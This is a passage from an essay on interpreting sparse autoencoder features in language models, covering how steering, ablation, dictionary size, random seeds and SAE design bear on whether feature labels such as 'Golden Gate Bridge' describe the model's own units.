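Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar mismatch between what makes SAE features fire and how they affect the output. They sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its direction favours most and used the list to compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firings that fall on tokens in the list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list rose, with a small adjustment for its rank.

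Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores close to zero. In roughly the last third, it was the other way round. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and fired on the word "primary". Steering it moderately had no clear effect, and steering it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

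The "primary" feature shows that a label can be right even when steering doesn't produce the labelled word. With the feature steered, the model wrote "school", as if continuing a sentence that had just reached "primary". This makes sense if the feature represents the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict the next one.

The difference also matters for steering in practice. Without selection, the steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. On AxBench, a benchmark where SAE features had steered poorly, the same kind of filter raised scores to two or three times the earlier SAE results, though asking the model in the prompt still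 did much better.

Most features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. This is little reason to doubt the bridge feature, which comes from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, because both measures are based on single tokens. A feature for an abstract topic could have a correct label, affect the model's behaviour and still score low on both.

### Does the model use the feature at natural strengths?

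Steering a feature to an unusually high strength may change a language model's output, but this doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the feature to produce that output. Che and Li (2026) raised this doubt in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and tested it by setting features to strengths they reach on ordinary text.

Che and Li examined two published features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. One fires mostly on names of players, films, cities and songs that the model has facts about, the other mostly on names it doesn't recognise. They reproduced an earlier finding that a strong push on the "unknown entity" feature makes the model decline to answer. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the push raised the share of replies without a substantive answer from 33% to 79%.

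They then set the feature to a value near the 95th percentile of its natural strengths, at the last token of the name only. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so there may have been no effect. When they used the strength the published steering reaches, which is higher than any in the unedited runs, the share rose by 12 points, still much less than 46. The difference is probably because the published method also edits every later token of the prompt.

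Che and Li's main test swaps natural strengths between matched prompts. Let p₀ be a question about a known entity and p₁ a similar question about an unknown one, and let z₀ and z₁ be the feature's natural strengths on them. Y(p, z) is the rate of non-answers on prompt p when the feature has strength z. Two ratios, with the differences averaged over all pairs, measure how much of the gap between the prompts moves with the feature:

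installed share = [Y(p₀, z₁) − Y(p₀, z₀)] / [Y(p₁, z₁) − Y(p₀, z₀)]

removed share = [Y(p₁, z₁) − Y(p₁, z₀)] / [Y(p₁, z₁) − Y(p₀, z₀)]

If the model relied entirely on this one feature to tell the two questions apart, both ratios would be 1. Che and Li also ran a rescue test on some representations. They disturbed an earlier layer so that the behaviour changed, restored the feature's natural value at a later layer, and measured how much of the change this reversed.

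| Representation | Installed share | Removed share | Rescued share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown entity" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| "Known entity" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammatical-number features together, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Che and Li made each of the two directions in the middle rows without an SAE, by subtracting the model's average activation on one kind of entity from its average on the other. The last row is a useful check on the method because it shows that swaps at natural strengths can transfer nearly all of a behaviour. The 147 features in that row, spread over six places in a very small model, help it choose between "is" and "are". By contrast, the intervals for all four effects of the single Gemma features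 include zero.

Another of their experiments suggests that the useful information was in the model's activation but not in the feature. The model answers questions about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* better when the prompt uses that name rather than the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs of names, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the other one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the strength of the "known entity" feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The label "known entity" fits the feature's firing reasonably well, but in this test the gain came from something else in the activation.

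The effect of steering also depends on how researchers write a value into the activation. For the grammatical-number features, Che and Li compared the usual method, which adds multiples of the feature directions, with one that adjusts the activation until the SAE's encoder outputs the requested strengths. The second method matched the requested strengths much more closely, but its installed share was 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the usual method. Later layers receive the activation, not the encoder's output. If the model uses a feature at all, it uses the direction in the activation, and the SAE's strength is only a measurement of it.

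Strength can also change what steering seems to show. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered one feature of a small Qwen model across a range of strengths. The feature had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from the examples that activated it most strongly. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. As they steered the feature upwards, disclaimers became rarer, and at the highest setting they vanished. At half that setting, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Only a minority of those replies were fully coherent, though a similar switch in a Gemma model, from disclaimers to a collective "we", was clean. They found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, because the replies had already degraded at the strengths where their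 style changed. Such switches may be uncommon, but where they occur, researchers who test only one strength will see only one of the direction's effects.

### The case for steering

Templeton and colleagues suspect that features need unnaturally large values because researchers usually change only one at a time. On a real passage about the bridge, the bridge feature probably fires along with features for San Francisco, famous landmarks and the word "bridge". Researchers who raise it alone may need a larger value to make up for the missing features. If so, a large clamp can be a crude imitation of a natural state, and Che and Li's small installed shares show only that neither of the two entity features is enough by itself, not that they have no effect. Che and Li make the same point and say that a weak result doesn't rule out other causal roles.

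Ablation, which sets a feature's strength to zero, has the opposite weakness. It can understate a feature that shares its job with others. Suppose that two features, A and B, both signal that a passage is about the bridge. The results depend on how later layers combine them:

| What later layers require | Remove A when both are on | Add A when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | No change | Full effect |
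| Both A and B | Effect disappears | No change |

In the first row, ablation shows no effect even though the model uses A every time. This may be what happened with the Llama direction in Che and Li's table, where installing the value transferred most of the behaviour and removing it had almost no effect. They cite earlier work in which later components of a model compensated for damaged ones. The Gemma direction looks more like the second row, although neither match is exact.

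Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in the Qwen model that may share a function, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup and explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, its recipes became sentence skeletons filled with placeholder words. None of the three labels suggests a role in writing recipes. Because the joint push is stronger, they compared it with pushes in random directions that distort the activation by the same amount. A strict detector found the placeholder pattern in 7 of 72 replies under joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 under random pushes, so the particular directions matter. But these pushes are large compared with the activation's usual length, so the doubt about natural use applies here too.

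Steering is therefore good evidence that later layers can respond to a direction, but weaker evidence that they normally do. The best evidence for normal use combines several tests, because ablation can miss a feature's contribution when other features make the same one, and clamping a feature to a large value can set off computations that the feature never triggers on its own.

### Words about the bridge and reasoning about the bridge

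Suppose that the model does ordinarily use the feature when it talks about the bridge. It might still represent only a set of words. To choose its next token, a language model gives every token t in its vocabulary a score by taking the dot product of the final activation with a learned list u_t. Each layer adds its result to the activation and leaves the rest in place. So if researchers add (c − f_i) · d_i in the middle of the model, the score of token t changes by roughly

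(c − f_i) · (u_t · d_i)

even if no later layer responds to the addition. This ignores a rescaling step before the scores. If the change is 5 points, the odds of that token against any token whose score stays the same rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A direction could make a model talk about the bridge in this way alone, simply by pointing towards the tokens "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge".

A second direction might be one that later layers use to infer facts about the bridge, such as its city or colour. Clamping either direction to a high value would make the model talk about the bridge. Even Golden Gate Claude's mentions of the toll and the fog don't show which kind of direction was clamped. Once "Golden Gate Bridge" appears in a reply, the model processes those words like any other text and can add such details from its ordinary knowledge.

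Researchers can test whether a feature's direction only favours bridge words by using a prompt whose answer doesn't name the bridge. For example, they could replace the Eiffel Tower feature with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the direction only favours bridge words, the model would still answer "Paris" or be pushed towards "Golden". If later layers use the direction to reason about a landmark, the model should answer "San Francisco".

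In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how features at one stage of the computation influence later ones, to study how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If the California features had only made the word "California" more likely, they would have favored a state as the answer instead of a city. Che and Li note that interventions in Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work can exceed a feature's typical strength, so this result doesn't fully settle how the model uses these features naturally. But an unnaturally strong intervention would be very unlikely to produce the correct capital of the substituted state by accident.

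Templeton and colleagues had found related evidence in Claude 3 Sonnet by ablating features, which doesn't require unusually high strengths. They gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The model answers Sacramento, and they ablated each active feature in turn to measure how much this reduced the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany, the most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team, which are the intermediate steps a person would need. When they changed the question to ask about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The model seemed to use the California feature only when the state was relevant.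 They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

The clearest clamping example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* concerns code. One feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that does so only by calling another. With this feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. A push towards words like "add" or "plus" would not produce the number 3, which follows only if something downstream adds 1 and 2. Without any clamp, the same feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence when the model worked out the result of code with an addition function. Both results are evidence that the feature does what its label describes.

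We would need this kind of evidence to say that the bridge feature represents the bridge rather than words about it, because Golden Gate Claude's behaviour is consistent with either.

### What interventions leave open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability needs the standards of causal inference, and they use refusal as an example. If editing an activation makes a model refuse more often, researchers can conclude that edits at that point change refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal. Joshi and colleagues also argue that labels and interventions cannot pin down a feature's meaning precisely, because several hypotheses usually fit all the results. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

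Steering a feature so that the model names a different capital helps distinguish an effect on the model's reasoning from an effect on its words. The result rules out some hypotheses about what the feature represents and leaves others. A feature for California might represent the state, the idea of the place whose capital is Sacramento, or a cluster of facts linking Sacramento, Los Angeles and Silicon Valley. Joshi and colleagues think that settling the meaning would require knowing what the model would have written on a particular prompt under an edit that nobody made. Even complete knowledge of this kind would be about the model's outputs, but the step from representing a thing to referring to it concerns the world outside the model.

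Clamping a feature for Zeus would presumably make the model talk about Zeus. Replacing it with a feature for Odin in a question about the god's weapon would presumably change the answer from a thunderbolt to a spear. We would want the same kinds of results from the bridge feature, but the Zeus feature has no real Zeus to refer to. Steering can show what part a feature plays inside the model, but a feature can play the same part whether or not its object exists. Theories of content address what else reference requires, and some appeal to how the bridge feature came to depend on the real bridge.

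### Is "I am the bridge" a mistake?

The steered model's statement is false, but even if the bridge feature has content, clamping makes it hard to maintain that the feature itself made an error. Such an error would matter because the ability to be wrong is one of the usual signs of genuine representation. Normally the encoder sets the feature's strength from the text. Under a clamp, c replaces the value the encoder would have computed, so the feature hasn't misrepresented anything as a bridge. Similarly, if someone holds the needle of a fuel gauge at "full" while the tank is empty, the dial gives a false reading, but the gauge has not mismeasured the fuel. We can call the reading false only because we already know that the device is a gauge, so the false reading can't be evidence that it is one.

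Steering a feature to ten times its observed maximum also pushes it far outside the range it normally takes. Even if the feature's strength normally expresses confidence that a passage is about the bridge, nothing in the model's ordinary operation determines what ten times complete confidence would mean.

Errors that occur without steering would be better evidence of misrepresentation. For example, the feature might fire on a photograph of a similar red bridge in another country, and later layers might then treat the scene as San Francisco. The feature would be working as usual but leading to a wrong result. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the feature is about, as it does for the weak firings on other bridges. Steering can help answer this by showing what later layers infer from the feature when it is active at natural strengths.

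The model may have output "I am the bridge", rather than just mentioning the bridge a lot, because the clamp applies at every token, including those at which the model computes who is speaking. Templeton and colleagues found another feature that seems to help represent the model's role as an assistant. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum, the model described itself as a person in answer to a question about its identity. Self-description evidently depends on the features present at that point, so clamping the bridge feature there might make the bridge the answer to "who are you?" as well as a topic. Researchers could check this by clamping the feature only on the tokens of the user's question. If the model then mentioned the bridge without claiming to be it, the location of the clamp would explain the strange claim, and the feature's content would not have to include anything about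 the model itself.

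## Are the labelled features the model's own units or products of the method?

A label can report content that the model already has only if the labelled feature belongs to the model. This isn't obvious for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, because the SAE is a separate network that researchers train after the model is finished, and deleting it doesn't change the model's output. Claude 3 Sonnet never computes the strength of its Golden Gate Bridge feature. It computes neuron activations, attention and the residual stream, and researchers use the SAE to calculate the feature's strength from the residual stream.

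Features aren't artificial just because the model doesn't compute them itself. A heart doesn't compute its own rate, but the rate is still a fact about the heart, and any careful doctor would measure the same one. By contrast, a surveyor could draw a map's grid at another angle or with wider squares without changing the land. If features are like heart rates, their labels can be true reports about the model, but if they are like grid squares, "Golden Gate Bridge" names a region whose borders come from the method.

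### Why researchers stopped labelling neurons

The model computes its neurons, so they are the obvious candidates for its own units. Researchers at first hoped that neurons would be these units, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. But a polysemantic neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and the names of rivers, so no short label describes it accurately.

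A small example shows how superposition produces such neurons. Suppose a model has only two neurons and needs three concepts, A, B and C. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with A and −0.5 with each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so later layers can tell that only A is present. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The model detects both concepts, at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out and the model can't tell which concepts are present. The scheme therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. It also makes neurons hard to label, since the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts.

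Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the superposition hypothesis as

x = Σ_j a_j · f_j

where there are many more directions f_j than dimensions, and almost all the strengths a_j are zero on any one token. Apart from a constant, this has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. It is natural, then, to treat the SAE's learned directions as estimates of the model's own, though an SAE would return directions either way.

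The strong feature hypothesis, the most ambitious version of this idea, holds that the model computes entirely with such directions, that each direction has one meaning a person could grasp, and that a long enough list of them would describe the whole model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, link this hypothesis to the hope that researchers could list every feature and so check, for example, that a model will never lie. They note that this hope seems to presuppose a single objective way of dividing the network into features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. If SAEs found canonical units, interpreters could still choose a wrong label, but they would be labelling one of the model's own units.

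### Splitting

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training, and the features change with it. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic study in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate features for the letters in such strings, the digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern near the bridge feature, where a single San Francisco feature in the smallest of their three dictionaries split into several narrower ones in the larger dictionaries.

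Feature splitting can be consistent with the view that the method discovers the model's own features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that together covered words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and counted a split if the second feature improved the classifier by more than a small threshold. It did for L but not for N. The choice of dictionary size affects whether L gets one feature or two, but the difference between "L" and "l" is in the text and the model has to handle it, so both labels could be true reports.

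### Absorption

Feature absorption is a worse problem because it leaves a general feature that matches no concept an interpreter would recognise. For example, an "algebra" feature may fire in place of a "math" feature.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and ignore the slight shrinkage that the penalty also produces. When the model reads "short", the activation is s + t. A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds it with both features at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary replaces t with the combined direction s + t, which has length √2. It rebuilds the same activation with this feature alone, leaving the "starts with S" feature off, and the penalty is only 1.41λ.

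The blue-square feature in the earlier example also reduced the penalty, but it needed an extra place in the dictionary because blue things come in other shapes. Absorption needs no extra place, because the word "short" never occurs without its initial S and so the dictionary never needs the direction t by itself. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept occurs only together with another. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known directions, and it recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a feature for the more general one that switched off whenever both were present.

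They then found a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. It classified them with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word, and a feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

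To check that the model depended on the S component of the "short" feature's direction, the researchers asked it for the first letter of the word and set each active feature to zero in turn. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they first deleted the S component from that feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

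So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature labelled "starts with S" did not fire. A feature's failure to fire is therefore poor evidence that the model has missed something. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except in 'short' and some other words", and it is hard to believe that the model works with that category. The feature's direction is a better candidate for something the model uses, because both features contribute to it and the spelling depends on it. Interpreters base labels on when a feature fires, and absorption distorts the firing much more than the direction.

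### Missing features and composite features

If larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones, a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. An added feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the dictionary already had.

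They used dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features, and found both kinds of feature. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, helped predict which kind a feature was. Features whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to be new. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. An interpreter with only the smaller dictionary would have had no "make sure" feature to label.

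Larger dictionaries fill such gaps, but they also produce features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE instead of on the model's activations. The new SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Rugby broke down into sport, words starting with R and references to Ireland, among other parts. To test the breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

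This is good evidence that the Einstein feature has internal structure, but weaker evidence that its parts are the real units, because the second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions and has its own sparsity penalty and a size that somebody chose. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and they didn't test dictionaries as large as the one that contains the bridge feature.

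### Training again with another random seed

A random seed determines the weights an SAE starts training with. If the features belong to the model, we might expect the seed to make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, using the same model and the same text in the same order. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

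By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for Meta's larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one of them. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

One unshared feature had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 on detection. Its partner in the other dictionary was a vague feature for single characters inside longer words, with a similarity of about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example because its label scored well, and shared features had better labels on average. But the example shows that a feature with a good label may have no counterpart in another training run.

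Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025). They also match the features of two dictionaries, but report the pairs' average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero.

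The 0.80 average doesn't contradict the 42%. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and picked the settings that gave the highest score. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than the standard ReLU design, while Song and colleagues found it more consistent, on different models and with different tuning.

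Song and colleagues also found that consistency depends heavily on how often a feature fires.

| Firings per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature for one bridge is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so the average for a whole dictionary may overstate its chance of reappearing in another training run. We can't tell whether it would reappear unless someone retrains the SAE and looks for it.

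Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect stability. Suppose that each activation is a sum of at most k features, and that no two combinations of k features add up to the same activation. Then, with enough varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and rebuild every activation perfectly must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs fall short of these conditions, and even those for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variance unexplained.

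Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present in each. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were common and most were rare, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the directions.

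Seed dependence doesn't prove that features are arbitrary, though. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on data with only 80 true directions. The learned features matched the true directions with a similarity of 0.95, but features from different runs matched each other at only 0.77, because a dictionary with spare room can pick different near-copies of the same direction each time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report something similar on a large scale. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupy regions of the activation space that recur across runs.

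An unstable feature may be like one axis of a surveyor's grid. Two surveyors can choose different axes for the same sheet of paper, because any two directions that aren't parallel will serve. If an unstable feature is one axis of a region that every training run finds, a label for the region might be a true report about the model's activations, but a label for the feature would describe a product of that particular run.

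Agreement between runs is only limited evidence that the features are the model's own units. The runs share the same training text, the same penalty and usually the same design, so they can share the same distortions. Absorption is one such distortion, since the penalty favours it whatever the seed.

### Features from random numbers

Another way to test whether features come from the model is to limit what the SAE can learn. If its scores barely change, they aren't evidence that the learning mattered. Korznikov and colleagues did this with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random, so training could change only the rule for when features fire. In another, they fixed the weights of the firing rule at random and let the directions change. In the mildest version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a similarity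 of at least 0.8 to their random starting values.

The mild version came close to a normal SAE on every measure. Its labels scored 0.87 on detection, against 0.90 for the normal SAE's. The harsher versions did worse, but still better than one might expect from random numbers. The table compares them on reconstruction and on a test that swaps feature strengths to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. The two columns come from two SAE designs.

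| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Firing rule fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The mild version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In Gemma's activation space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. It is also above the 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used to match features between Gemma dictionaries. The harsher versions are the better test, and on those the trained SAE does clearly better at reconstruction and editing.

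But they also show that a good label may depend little on the feature's direction. With the firing weights fixed at random, about 30% of the features still had labels scoring above 0.7. A dictionary of 73,728 random detectors will contain some that by chance respond to text a person can describe. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs as such.

They also cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues whose title states its result. A transformer is the type of network used in language models, and a randomly initialised one has learned nothing from text. Even so, it computes its activations from the tokens it receives, so the activations differ from one text to another, and an SAE can pick up those differences. A feature could fire on every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge because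 those words are in the input, even if the network has learned nothing about bridges.

This helps the projection theorist. An interpreter could write an accurate, high-scoring label for a feature of an untrained network, although the network has no concepts for the label to report. But the untrained network can't use the feature. Replacing its Texas features with California features would not make it answer "Sacramento". Steering results that show later layers using a direction in reasoning are therefore much stronger evidence that the direction is the model's own unit than a good label score is.

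### Each design presupposes a shape for concepts

The choice of SAE design affects the features, as do dictionary size and random seed. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues prove that the common SAE designs can each be understood as a linear calculation followed by a move to the nearest point in some allowed set. The allowed set differs between designs and limits the shape of the region of activations on which a feature can fire.

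In the ReLU design, a feature fires when w · x + b is positive, so the activations that trigger it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that activations for small, medium and large objects point the same way and have lengths of 1, 2 and 3. A boundary at 2.5 isolates the large objects and one at 1.5 isolates the small ones, but no single ReLU feature can fire on the medium ones alone, even if "medium" is a distinct category in the model. In the TopK design, only the features with the highest values fire, and the regions where they fire depend on the angle of the activation, so groups that differ only in length are again hard to separate. TopK also uses the same number of features for every activation, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

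Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions. For a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, the best ReLU feature reached a perfect F1 score of 1. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, no ReLU feature scored above 0.5. They then designed SpaDE, whose features fire according to the distance between the activation and a learned point, and its best features scored 1 on both clusters. In another test, with clusters that needed between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK represented each cluster well only when it had more active features than the cluster had dimensions.

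Real models do seem to contain concepts that no single direction can represent. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. An interpreter who labelled features one at a time might find "Monday" and "weekend" and miss the circle. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE suits every case, since it has its own assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from one another.

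They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". This is true of any instrument and doesn't mean that the instrument makes up what it shows. But the proof does rule out arguments from absence. Even if no feature in a dictionary deserves the label "medium", the model might still have the concept in a form that the SAE's design can't isolate.

### Bridge, bridge in fog, San Francisco landmark

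Suppose a small dictionary contains a feature for San Francisco landmarks, a larger one contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and an even larger one contains a feature for the bridge in fog. All three features fire on a sentence about fog rolling over the bridge, and all three labels score well. To count only one of these features as the model's own unit, we would need a reason to prefer it to the others.

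Dictionary size gives no reason to think the model uses one feature rather than the other, because researchers choose the size, and Leask and colleagues call that choice subjective. Stability across seeds probably favours the landmark feature, since common features reappear more reliably than rare ones. But being easy to find again doesn't make a feature the one the model uses, just as measuring height more reliably than blood pressure doesn't make height more important to a patient's health.

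How later layers respond is a better guide. If the model represents the bridge and the fog as separate directions, the foggy-bridge feature is like the blue square, a single name for two things that happen to occur together. Researchers could push the activation along the bridge direction, along the fog direction, and along both at once. If the effect of the joint push were the sum of the other two, there would be no reason to count the foggy bridge as a unit. If the joint push did something extra, such as making the model mention the view from a particular hill, later layers would be responding to the combination itself. The results would rarely be this clear, because later layers are not linear and almost any two pushes interact a little, so being a unit of the model may well be a matter of degree.

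One feature's success also does not have to count against the others, because one system can be truly described at several grains. Williams and colleagues hold this about organisms, organs and cells, and a geographer can divide the same country into provinces or river basins without error. On this view, "San Francisco landmark" and "Golden Gate Bridge" can both be correct labels for real patterns. The discovery view survives, provided its defenders give up the idea that each label names the one true unit at that point in the model.

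I think this reply is right about features that nest inside one another, as the bridge does among the landmarks. It works less well for dictionaries that cut across each other. If one run divides a region of activations into "bridge" and "fog" and another divides it into "gloomy scenery" and "famous engineering", both may rebuild the activations equally well. Whether both describe the model truly depends on whether each predicts what happens when researchers intervene. The usual scores can't settle this because, as the random baselines show, they are too easy to do well on. Without a test by intervention, the appeal to many grains would also admit Grindrod's strips of paper, which rebuild words but have nothing to do with their meanings.

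### Information without a feature

The strong feature hypothesis has a further weakness, which no choice of size or design would remove. It assumes that a model represents every fact by having a feature for it. In 2024 a critic who worked on SAEs challenged this assumption using Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents a fact explicitly if some part of it stands for the fact, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents the fact tacitly if it behaves as the fact requires but no part of it stands for the fact.

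Dennett argues that not all knowledge can be explicit. Suppose a chess player moves knights correctly by consulting an internal statement of the rule. Something in the player must then apply the statement to the board. If that took another internal statement, something would have to apply that one too, and so on. At some point the player must simply be built to move the knight correctly. Similarly, if a language model understood the bridge only by activating a bridge feature, we would still have to explain how the rest of the network uses the feature correctly.

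The critic's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that examines many possible continuations before it moves. It may choose one move over another because the positions that follow are better on average. That reason exists only in the search as a whole and need not be written down anywhere in the program.

Conversely, a network might have a real internal variable that corresponds to nothing in the text, like a counter that tracks how many times a program's loop has run. An interpreter who looked only at the passages where the variable is active would see no pattern and might dismiss it as noise, while researchers who knew the surrounding computation could easily explain it.

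A defender of the discovery view can accept all this. She needs only some features, such as those for Texas and California, to be explicit representations that later layers use, and the evidence for these is good. The argument does count against treating a list of labelled features as an inventory of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet might encode the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge crosses a strait, or that a visitor should bring a jacket, in many weights acting together, without a feature for either fact. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" could then be true of its feature and still leave out much of what the model has learned about the bridge.

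## Does naming a feature give it content?

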